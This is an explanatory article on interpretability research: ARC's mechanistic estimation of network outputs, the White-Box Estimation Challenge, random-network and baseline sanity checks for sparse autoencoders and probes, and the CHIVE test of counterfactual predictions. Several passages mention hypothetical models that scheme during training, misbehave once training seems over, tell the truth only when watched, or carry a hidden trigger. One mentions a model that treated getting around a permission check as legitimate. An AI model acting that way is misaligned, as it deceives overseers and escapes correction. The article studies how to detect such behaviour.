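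In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler kind of network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a plain stack of layers with one matrix of weights for each layer. Its width, n, is the number of values in each layer, and its nonlinear function is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They drew the weights at random and did no training. Their algorithm takes the weights of one such network and estimates its average outputs over inputs drawn from a standard bell curve.

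One can calculate the average output of a single ReLU unit without running it. Suppose the unit has two independent standard normal inputs, with weights 3 and 4. Their weighted sum follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the average after ReLU is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Sampling would take about 85,000 runs to get typically within 0.01 of this average.

Deeper layers are harder, because after ReLU the numbers no longer follow a bell curve and are correlated with one another. Wu and colleagues keep track of them using cumulants, which are summary statistics of a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and those of third and higher order measure departures from a bell curve. The method, cumulant propagation, works as follows:

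1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly.
2. At each weight matrix, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums.
3. At each ReLU, approximate the function by a polynomial and use it to update the cumulants, up to some maximum order K.
4. At the end, report the first-order cumulants as the estimated average outputs.

Raising K makes the estimate more accurate for wide networks but costs more, since n numbers have about n³ third-order cumulants.

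Wu and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of layers, a version of this method has a mean squared error of O(ε²) and runs in time O(n²/ε²). Sampling achieves the same error in the same time, because it needs 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each. When ε² is O(1/n²), storing the cumulants more compactly reduces the method's running time to O(n/ε²), a factor of n faster than sampling. The proof applies to networks with polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU, and the guarantee holds on average over random weights.

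The tests used ReLU networks of width 256. In networks with two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, they had about 10 to 100 times less. With eight, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. The gains are in the number of operations, not running time, because minor steps take up most of the running time in the current code.

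The results for rare events are the most relevant to ARC's purpose. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU of a four-layer network with a test of whether a number exceeds 3, then compared their mechanistic estimate with sampling from 5,695 random runs, which needed similar computation. When an event is rarer than one in 5,695, sampling that many runs is less accurate than guessing zero. The mechanistic estimate had a relative error below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that threshold, and it beat the alternatives until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than the threshold.

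### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

Wu and colleagues had shown that their method outperforms sampling on wide, shallow networks. In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, opened a public contest on networks whose shape makes estimation harder. Under the rules in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, entrants may use any method, including sampling, to estimate the average outputs of random networks. ARC wrote that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

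The networks in the first phase were 256 wide and 32 layers deep. The best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. A mechanistic entry based on cumulant propagation did not do well, according to *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*. For the second phase, the organisers made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

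*Everything we tried*, by a contestant called 504aldo, describes the second phase in September, when 504aldo was about tenth on the public leaderboard. Submissions closed on 17 October. The score multiplies an entry's squared error by the share of the computing budget it uses, so lower is better. Pure sampling scored about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, and 504aldo's version of cumulant propagation scored 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, which is about 200 times lower. The leading entries were more accurate than 504aldo's and used less computing.

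The change of shape probably explains much of the reversal. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of their method, relative to the variance of the output, is at most c_K(L/n)^K for a network with L hidden layers of width n, where c_K depends only on K. Between the two phases, L/n fell from 1/8 to 1/64, which lowers the conjectured limit by a factor of 512 if K is 3. The contest is therefore good evidence that mechanistic estimates can beat sampling by a wide margin when networks are wide enough for their depth, but it doesn't support the claim that they can match sampling on every architecture. The results at 32 layers don't refute that claim either, since an undiscovered mechanistic method may do better.

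One of 504aldo's improvements also complicates the link between estimation and understanding. Calculating the fourth-order cumulants in full would have taken too much computation. The contestant noticed that an important part of them was roughly proportional to the covariances and fitted one constant per layer on eight networks, which halved the error without extra computation. Why the pattern holds is an open question. By the strict rule of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), this step is not mechanistic, because it assumes that new networks will resemble the eight. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* say that the judges of a separate prize for ideas are less interested in methods that rely heavily on fine-tuned constants.

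### Trained networks and real data

Random weights contain very little structure to explain, so success with them is only a first step. Training selects weights that work together, and a method that presumes independence will miss this until an explanation accounts for it. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights is trained, but it had not solved this case. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem that involves finding structure and using it, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

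*AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. ARC does not think researchers are close to fully understanding even these, so size is not the main obstacle. ARC treats an explanation of such a model as a mechanistic estimate of the model's loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and has since returned to run it, divides its programme into two bets in *Returning to ARC* (2026). The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. He thinks this very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising pattern they have found. The second is that explaining a network is not much harder than training it, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious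 goals before AI makes its work obsolete. At present, the only way to predict how many randomly generated mathematics problems GPT-5.6 will solve is to run it on them and count.

Even a procedure that finds explanations might leave out what matters most. A commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* points out that a model may be scheming, which means behaving well in training for the sake of other goals, without this affecting its training performance. An explanation of limited size would have to cover the scheming without wasting space on everything else that doesn't affect performance. Someone at ARC replied that ARC has much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026 than a year earlier, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

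Real inputs raise another difficulty because nobody can write down a formula for the requests that people send to a chatbot. One can only measure how often they ask for help with homework, for example. ARC proposes to learn about the inputs by sampling and about the model mechanistically. It argues that training has optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, possibly by deceiving them, while nothing has optimised the world's data in that way. In the simplest case, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown centre. One can estimate the centre from T examples and then calculate the model's average output over the whole curve. The squared error still shrinks only in proportion to 1/T, as with sampling, but it starts lower. ARC has spent little time on harder cases.

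### Rare inputs and unfamiliar inputs

A mechanistic estimate, like a failure rate found by sampling, holds only for a stated distribution of inputs. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton imagines a model that infers the current year from each input. Suppose it misbehaves only when it infers with high confidence that its training is over. On inputs like its training data, the probability of misbehaviour might be 10⁻¹², and an estimator could get this figure exactly right. But a few years later, nearly every newspaper article that users paste in might trigger the misbehaviour.

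A low enough probability of failure offers some protection against a change in distribution. If no input is more than k times as likely in the new distribution as in the old one, the probability of failure can rise by at most a factor of k. A failure rate of 10⁻¹⁸ would still be at most 10⁻⁹ after a shift that made some inputs up to a billion times more likely. But this limit does not apply to inputs that the old distribution could not produce, such as reports of events that had not yet happened.

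ARC's answer is to keep changing the distribution during training, searching for ones that make catastrophes likely. The estimator could in principle work with any distribution that someone can describe formally, even one that nobody can sample from. For example, a model might behave catastrophically only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factorised. A tester can't construct that input but can describe it precisely. How well this protects against unfamiliar situations depends on whether the search finds distributions that include them.

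Christiano expects explanations to help more directly. If he knew why a model's answers are accurate on its training data, he could predict which changes would make them inaccurate. For instance, the model might tell the truth only when it believes it is in training. This is a stronger claim than the matching sampling principle, which limits error only on the distribution it specifies. If colour and size had agreed in every photograph of the berries, a false account on which the network uses size would have given perfect estimates in every context drawn from the first farm. Only the requirement that the estimate be mechanistic rules out that account, because the network's weights do not imply it.

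ARC also does not expect people to read the explanations, which may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm would use them to produce the estimate. Nobody could check such an explanation by reading it, so people would have to test its estimates. They could not directly test an estimate that an event has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Confidence in that figure would have to come from a proof about the method or from the method's record on events common enough to count.

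## The view that an explanation must beat simple baselines

ARC compares an estimate of a network's behaviour with what sampling would achieve using the same amount of computation. Researchers can apply a similar test to any prediction. According to the last of the five views, a correct prediction supports an explanation only if simpler methods, known as baselines, fail to make it.

A successful prediction supports a claim only if the prediction would have been less likely to succeed had the claim been false. Someone who sells a cold remedy can safely predict that most customers will feel better within two weeks, because most people with colds do. Similarly, suppose a researcher claims that a chatbot refuses to explain bomb-making because a "danger" feature becomes active inside it. The researcher could correctly predict thousands of refusals, but so could anyone who has used a chatbot. A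 harmless request that happens to activate the feature would be a better test, since only the researcher's explanation gives a reason to expect a refusal.

### What each baseline rules out

Suppose a company's chatbot grants or refuses refunds, and a researcher claims that it grants them when an internal feature for customer anger is active. This explanation predicts the chatbot's decisions well. Each baseline in the table represents another possible reason for that success, and the researcher can set that reason aside if the explanation clearly beats the baseline.

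| Baseline | How it works here | Rival account |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest output | Predict "refund" every time | The chatbot grants most requests |
| Nearest neighbour | Copy the decision on the most similar past request | Similar requests get similar answers, whatever the mechanism |
| Reading the transcript | Have a person or another language model read the conversation | The customer's words give the decision away |
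| Asking the model | Ask the chatbot what it would decide | The chatbot can report its own behaviour |
| Plain probe | Fit a small classifier to the internal state, using past decisions | The state holds the information, and the "anger" feature adds nothing |
| Prompt | Tell the chatbot to treat the customer as angry | An instruction changes the decision as well as altering the feature does |
| Random network or random features | Apply the same method where there is nothing learned to find | The method produces such results anyway |

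Prompting is a baseline for claims about control. If the researcher says that the feature lets the company make the chatbot more generous, the company will want to know whether it could get the same result by asking the chatbot to be more generous. Other kinds of prediction need other baselines, such as sampling outputs to estimate a failure rate.

### Scoring an explanation against a baseline

A raw accuracy figure does not show how hard the predictions were. If the explanation has accuracy a and the baseline has accuracy b, the baseline leaves an error of 1 − b. The share of this remaining error that the explanation closes is

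(a − b) / (1 − b).

Suppose the explanation predicts 92% of the chatbot's decisions correctly. The chatbot grants 80% of requests, so always guessing "refund" is right 80% of the time. Nearest neighbour is right 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 requests, the explanation gets 80 wrong, nearest neighbour 100 and always guessing "refund" 200. The explanation therefore makes (0.92 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 60% fewer errors than always guessing "refund", but only (0.92 − 0.90)/(1 − 0.90) = 20% fewer than nearest neighbour.

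On a test of 100 requests, the explanation's lead over nearest neighbour would be only two requests, which could easily be luck. The formula also assumes that perfect prediction is possible, but a chatbot that draws its words at random may decide the same request differently on different runs. If nobody could predict more than 95% of its decisions, nearest neighbour would be only five points below the maximum, and the explanation would have gained two of those points, or 40%.

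An explanation can also be useful without beating the baseline. One that predicts only 88% of decisions does worse than nearest neighbour, but it may be right about many of the 100 requests that nearest neighbour gets wrong. The relevant measure is then the uplift, the gain from adding the explanation to the baseline. To measure it fairly, the researcher has to decide, before seeing the test results, when to trust each method.

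### The same method on a random network

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to match by chance. The equivalent in interpretability is to run a method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and see whether the method still returns an explanation.

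In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tried this with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that the maps could still look plausible after the network's weights were randomised. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised a related control for probes, in which they gave each word an arbitrary label and trained a probe to recover it. A probe that can learn arbitrary labels may be memorising words, so its success at finding real parts of speech is weak evidence about the network.

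*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the random network into a statistical test. The researcher applies the method to the trained network and to B random copies, and counts the copies that score at least as well. The p-value, which limits how often the test will raise a false alarm, is

p = (1 + number of such copies) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

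The paper applied this test to BERT, an early language model from Google, using 100 random copies. Probes on every layer of the trained model distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones clearly better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only those on the middle layers beat the copies. The other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is already in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for the tokens at the input, and survives a pass through random layers.

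In another experiment, researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small model's internal states as it read their names. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%, while passing them through the trained layers raised it slightly. The model had therefore learned something about geography beyond what its embeddings contained, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

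In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and, as a control, on copies with random weights. For each of 100 features per SAE, a separate language model read passages that activated the feature and wrote a description of it. This second model then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other passages were the ones that activated the feature. The resulting interpretability scores were similar for trained and random weights in the largest model, but noticeably lower for random weights in the smallest.

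Random networks can score well because they scramble their input the same way every time, so each word still leaves a consistent trace. In an untrained model, one feature responded to the word "papers" and another to "trainers", so both were easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

### Random features in a trained network

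Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE's encoder decides which features are active, and its decoder rebuilds the internal state by adding up a direction for each one. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds: one with fixed random directions, one with a fixed random encoder, and one whose directions had to stay near their random starting points.

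Taking the best restricted SAE on each measure, they report 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, where the second figure is for the fully trained SAE. They conclude that the restricted SAEs match the trained ones. The results for one design of SAE, on one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, are less uniform:

| SAE | Share of variation rebuilt | Probing | Editing |
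|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most informative feature, and guessing scores 0.50. The most convincing result is that fixed random directions achieve most of the gain over guessing, probably because, with more than 70,000 features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

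The editing result is weaker than it looks. A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that Parisians speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. Fixed random directions do little better than that. Only the SAE with directions near their starting points matches the trained one, and its directions are not very random. They must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction within this limit can have a similarity of about 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to its starting point. Two random directions in a space this large typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that these directions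 have virtually no chance of matching a given feature exactly, but training could still turn them a long way towards it.

Across the layers, models and restrictions tested, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. So training usually helps, but the scores are close enough that a good score is poor evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features.

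A separate experiment supports this conclusion without a random baseline. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial internal states from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four SAE designs on them. All four rebuilt about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

### Sparse autoencoders against probes and prompts

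If an SAE finds the concepts a network uses, it ought to make those concepts easier to detect. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They trained probes on SAE features and compared them with five standard methods applied directly to the internal states, including nearest neighbour and logistic regression, the usual plain probe.

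Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes improve results when added to a practitioner's other methods. Comparing the probes with each rival in turn would not have shown this. They imagined a practitioner who tries a "quiver" of methods on one set of examples, picks the best and uses it on new ones. With plenty of data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. SAE probes also did not help on average when examples were few or one answer was rare, and they did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong.

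Earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes that used features from every token of a text instead of only the last. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the plain probes in that comparison still used only the last token. When the researchers added a plain probe that also used the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins had depended on a weak baseline.

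*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) added a test of control. For each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, a method had to detect the concept in a text and steer a model towards writing about it. A language model scored the steered answers from 0 to 2 separately for presence of the concept, relevance to the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score was a kind of average that drops sharply if any of the three scores is low. The table gives averages over four layers in two Gemma models.

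| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average states with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Plain probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
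| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Simple methods beat the SAEs on both tasks. Counting words requires no access to the network, so if it works nearly as well as a probe on the detection task, success at that task mostly reflects what is in the text and is poor evidence about what the network does with it.

Detection and steering correspond to seeing and doing in Pearl's ladder, and a method can be good at the first but bad at the second. The plain probe was among the best methods for detection but the worst in the table for steering. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose a better SAE feature, detection improved greatly but steering did not improve at all.

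In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and said it would give SAE research lower priority. Korznikov and colleagues cite this report and AxBench as reasons to doubt that SAEs recover meaningful features.

In the later paper *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose and labelled SAE features with a new procedure that uses labelled examples, and came close to LoRA's performance on AxBench. Even when they used only the parts of the procedure that rely on interpreting features, the features they chose had surprisingly strong effects of the kind their labels described. Poor labels therefore seem to explain much of the original failure. But LoRA scored well below prompting in the original comparison, so matching it would not make SAEs the best way to steer a model. The full procedure also gives up one of the main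 attractions of SAEs, their ability to find features without labelled examples.

### When the metric is at fault

A defender of SAEs can reply that when they only tie with a random baseline, the test may be at fault rather than the method. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words than features in earlier layers, and some of these broad features were still easy to describe. In the random networks, features mostly responded to one word or a few. The average interpretability score hid this difference because it measures only how easy a feature is to describe, so a single-word feature can score as well as a broader one. Heap and colleagues therefore say their result does not show that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

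Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six measures in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. Scores on two of them could get worse as an SAE was trained for longer, so taken at face value these measures would favour an untrained SAE. When Chanin repeated one of the two at a common setting, on the same SAE but with different random choices, the score varied by 23% of its average.

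The other measures were steadier but often not sensitive enough to detect the differences that matter. On the usual probing test with a single feature, two scores from single runs had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The reported gap between trained and random SAEs on probing was 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three runs, which helps, but a gap of this size is still near the limit of what the test can detect. A version based on the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.004 and was the most reliable measure in the audit.

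A faulty metric weakens the case for SAEs as much as the case against them. Researchers had cited high interpretability scores as evidence that SAEs find a network's real features. If random networks and restricted SAEs can get similar scores, the scores no longer support that claim, even if the features are real.

### Discovery and prediction

Baselines such as probes can only be used to look for concepts that a researcher has already thought of. To train a probe for anger, a researcher needs examples of angry and calm customers, and so must already suspect that anger matters. An SAE produces thousands of candidate features without such labeled examples, and one of them may represent something nobody had considered. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this difference, since the methods that beat SAEs in their tests all require the researcher to specify the concept in advance.

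Kantamneni and colleagues made two such discoveries. In a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one SAE feature responded to ungrammatical text but often didn't match the labels. Many of the mismatched sentences turned out to be ungrammatical despite their labels. A quarter of the labels were wrong, according to a majority vote of three language models. In a collection of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a feature that distinguished the two fairly well responded mainly to punctuation. This led the researchers to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space, a difference unrelated to how either writes.

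They later showed that a plain probe could reveal both problems, and they count this against SAEs. The comparison seems a little unfair, because by then they knew what to look for. On the mislabelled sentences, the single SAE feature also agreed with the corrected labels considerably more often than the plain probe did. A fairer contest would give two teams the same network and the same amount of time, one with an SAE and the other with probes and transcripts, and count the discoveries that hold up in later tests. Those tests matter because a list of thousands of features will contain many that look like discoveries, and anyone would still need prediction to tell which are real.

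### Baselines that need unavailable information

A baseline can also win by using information that nobody will have when the explanation is needed. The trained methods in AxBench had up to 144 labelled examples for each concept. For a concept like the Golden Gate Bridge, a language model can write these for a fraction of a cent each. But a tester who suspects a backdoor has no examples of the trigger, so a probe trained on such examples would not be a useful baseline. Asking the model what it would do has a similar problem if the worry is that the model would conceal the answer.

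This is a reason to match the baseline to the intended use, which can count for or against an explanation. Nearest neighbour is a realistic alternative for a company with a million past refund decisions, so an explanation has to beat it there, but a company about to launch its first chatbot has no past decisions to copy. Likewise, researchers who use labelled examples to choose an SAE's features should compare the SAE with a probe trained on the same examples.

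### Pragmatic interpretability

Pragmatic interpretability, a proposal that gained support in 2025, is to judge interpretability by practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues describe it as a shift from "using model internals to understand or explain behaviour" to improving methods against measurable stand-ins for a real goal. For example, a team that wants to catch deceptive models might plant a deceptive habit in a model and see which methods reveal it.

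Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, so researchers have judged SAEs by substitutes, such as how accurately they rebuild internal states. Kantamneni, Neel Nanda and colleagues argue that if SAEs really improve understanding, they should also improve performance on a "real, hard-to-fake" task. An appealing explanation of a feature won't raise the score on such a task unless it leads to something that works.

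*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares this outlook but warns that a practical test, like any other, can mislead if it lacks a random control and an estimate of its uncertainty. The choice of task also matters. A team that wanted to steer a model but measured only detection in AxBench would have picked the plain probe, which is among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Joshi and colleagues warn about this kind of failure.

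The best method for a task may also involve no understanding of the network. Prompting worked best in the steering contest, yet someone can write a good prompt without knowing anything about a model's internals. A pragmatist can accept this and say that the company with the refund chatbot needs reliable decisions, whether or not anyone understands them. Someone who wants understanding can't take success on a practical task as proof that a method provides it.

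Whether an explanation beats the baselines also depends on which ones people have thought of. When Kantamneni and colleagues built a better plain probe, SAEs lost more than half of their wins, although neither the SAEs nor the network had changed. It would be odd to say that the researchers had understood the network until they built a better probe. The view is more plausible as a rule about evidence. The earlier wins were a reason to think that the SAEs revealed something a plain probe could not, and the better probe showed that the reason was a bad one.

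## Does reading a network's internals improve predictions about edited prompts?

One way to test an explanation against simpler methods is to edit a prompt and ask someone to predict how the model's answer will change. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) measures the counterfactual simulatability of explanations. A person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts what the model would do with other inputs. A good explanation is both general, meaning that it allows predictions about inputs it was not written for, and precise, meaning that those predictions are right.

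A model's explanation of one answer does not always show how it would answer an edited prompt. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1 gram. This doesn't show whether the model would say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because that depends on what the model has learned about dollar bills. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) uses this example to argue that the edited input has to stay close to the original, because otherwise the test mostly measures how well a person can guess what the model has learned.

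The first large automated tests of this kind were discouraging. In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 predict how two small language models would answer yes-or-no questions on twelve topics, such as hiring decisions and harmful requests. They built the questions from templates with five gaps and reserved some of the phrases that filled them for the test questions. They also avoided questions with a correct answer, because an explanation that only taught calculus would help someone predict a model that is good at calculus without containing any information about the model.

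Before each prediction, GPT-4 read the ten most similar questions from an earlier set, together with the model's answers and sometimes explanations of those answers. Some explanations were the model's own reasoning, some were similar questions with different answers, and others used the network's internals to score how much each word mattered. Averaged over all the topics, no kind of explanation led to better predictions than the ten questions and answers alone. GPT-4 predicted better when Mills and colleagues gave it explanations they knew to be correct, so it was able to use a good explanation.

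### CHIVE

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, ran a similar test with much stronger models, on behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system is called CHIVE, for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits, and it has four steps:

1. Run the model under study 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
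2. Have a second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour.
3. Have this investigator edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measure how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. Have a separate judge score how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain an animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. With the values 10 and 2, the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 runs. When the investigator renamed the parameters to a and b, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30.

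Other edits supported the idea that the names caused Gemma's mistake. With the names "upper" and "lower", it made the mistake about 57% of the time. Removing the rest of the script made little difference. Adding a comment that explained what max and min really did reduced the error rate only from 87% to 73%.

Karvonen and colleagues turn these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it changed the rate by at most 15, and they discard the cases in between. Renaming the parameters changed the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true, while a claim that the comment would matter is false. The false claims are hard to spot because each is about an edit that the investigator thought worth trying.

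The investigator's written explanations are often persuasive but may be wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues count only the measured results. They also removed claims that involved vague mechanisms, edits that changed several things at once or results they could not reproduce, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

### Three tools and a transcript

The predictor is another language model. It reads the conversation and one claim, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. The baseline predictor has nothing else to go on. The others can also consult one of three tools up to five times:

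- An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions in plain English about another model's internal states.
- A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes an internal state in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, make one by training two copies of the model together. One copy turns an internal state into text, and the other tries to rebuild the state from the text. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true descriptions.
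- An SAE lists the most active features, with a short description of each.

None of the tools helped. The table gives the AUROC for three different predictors on the claims about Gemma.

| What the predictor could use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
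| Transcript and SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

Gemini did much worse with the NLA than without it. Karvonen and colleagues also found no improvement when they studied a different model, Qwen3-8B, with or without visible reasoning. Predictions still didn't improve when they gave the predictor more calls to the tools and more internal states per call, or when they let Claude Fable 5 work overnight on better prompts for using each tool.

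### Why the tools did not help

The predictors did pay attention to the interpretability tools. In one example, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool described in its prompt, so changing that default stopped the lookup. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA described Gemma's internal states in terms of famous streamers. The predictor concluded that the name came from Gemma's own knowledge rather than the prompt, and lowered its estimated probability that changing the default would matter from 56% to 32%.

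In another case, the NLA helped the predictor explain why Gemma misread a piece of computer-generated code as a trick to "prevent compiler optimizations". The predictor at first attributed the mistake to the surrounding code. The NLA's descriptions mentioned only the supposed trick, not the surrounding code, so the predictor correctly switched to attributing the mistake to a memorised association between the code and the trick.

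With the NLA, the predictor more often predicted that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not, and these changes roughly cancelled out.

The main problem seems to be that the tools describe what a state contains but not what it causes. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but the transcript generally showed these already. Karvonen and colleagues checked the descriptions for 479 edits that changed the behaviour. The descriptions that the predictor read stated a causal link between that part of the prompt and the behaviour for only three edits (0.6%). Reading the descriptions for every token raised this to only 1.2%. Weaker hints were common, but adding them to the transcript-only predictions improved the AUROC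 by just 0.001.

### What the null result covers

Karvonen and colleagues let the predictors read internal states but not change them. Someone who can patch a state or edit the prompt can come close to running the experiment, which would leave little to predict. The result therefore concerns observation, the "seeing" rung of Pearl's causal ladder. It is not evidence against interchange interventions or other methods that change the network, because the test excluded them.

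The test also favours the transcript as a source of evidence. This is hard to avoid because every claim is about an edit to the prompt, so the predictor can always read the suspected cause. A tool that reads the network's internals can add less here than it could if the cause were missing from the text.

Karvonen and colleagues discuss what this means for Anthropic's safety reports in a post published with the paper. Anthropic uses the same kinds of tool to study new models before release, often where nobody can check the answer. Many of the behaviours in those reports are more sophisticated than a coding mistake, and the model may represent them more clearly. The reports also tend to include claims about what a model believed, for example that it viewed getting around a permission check as legitimate.

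But such a claim is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it believed otherwise, which is a counterfactual. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive evidence and testing them with interventions where possible. They still think the tools are valuable, because no other method provides the same evidence about internal states. They also point out that most of the case studies don't report what someone could have concluded from the transcript alone. Without that comparison it's hard to say how much the tools contributed.

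The tools might instead be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for choosing between them, but four cases examined by Karvonen and colleagues do not show that anyone needed an NLA to think of the right hypothesis. In each case, an NLA had revealed the cause of some odd behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data contained prompts that someone had translated into English, but not the replies. The researchers described each behaviour, without the cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses. In every case, each model named the right cause within its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The NLA may still have helped to confirm the cause.

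### Training a model to predict its own responses

The same experiments were more useful as training data. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models, one on about 37,000 claims about itself and the other on about 40,000. After a conversation, the model had to say whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed what it did.

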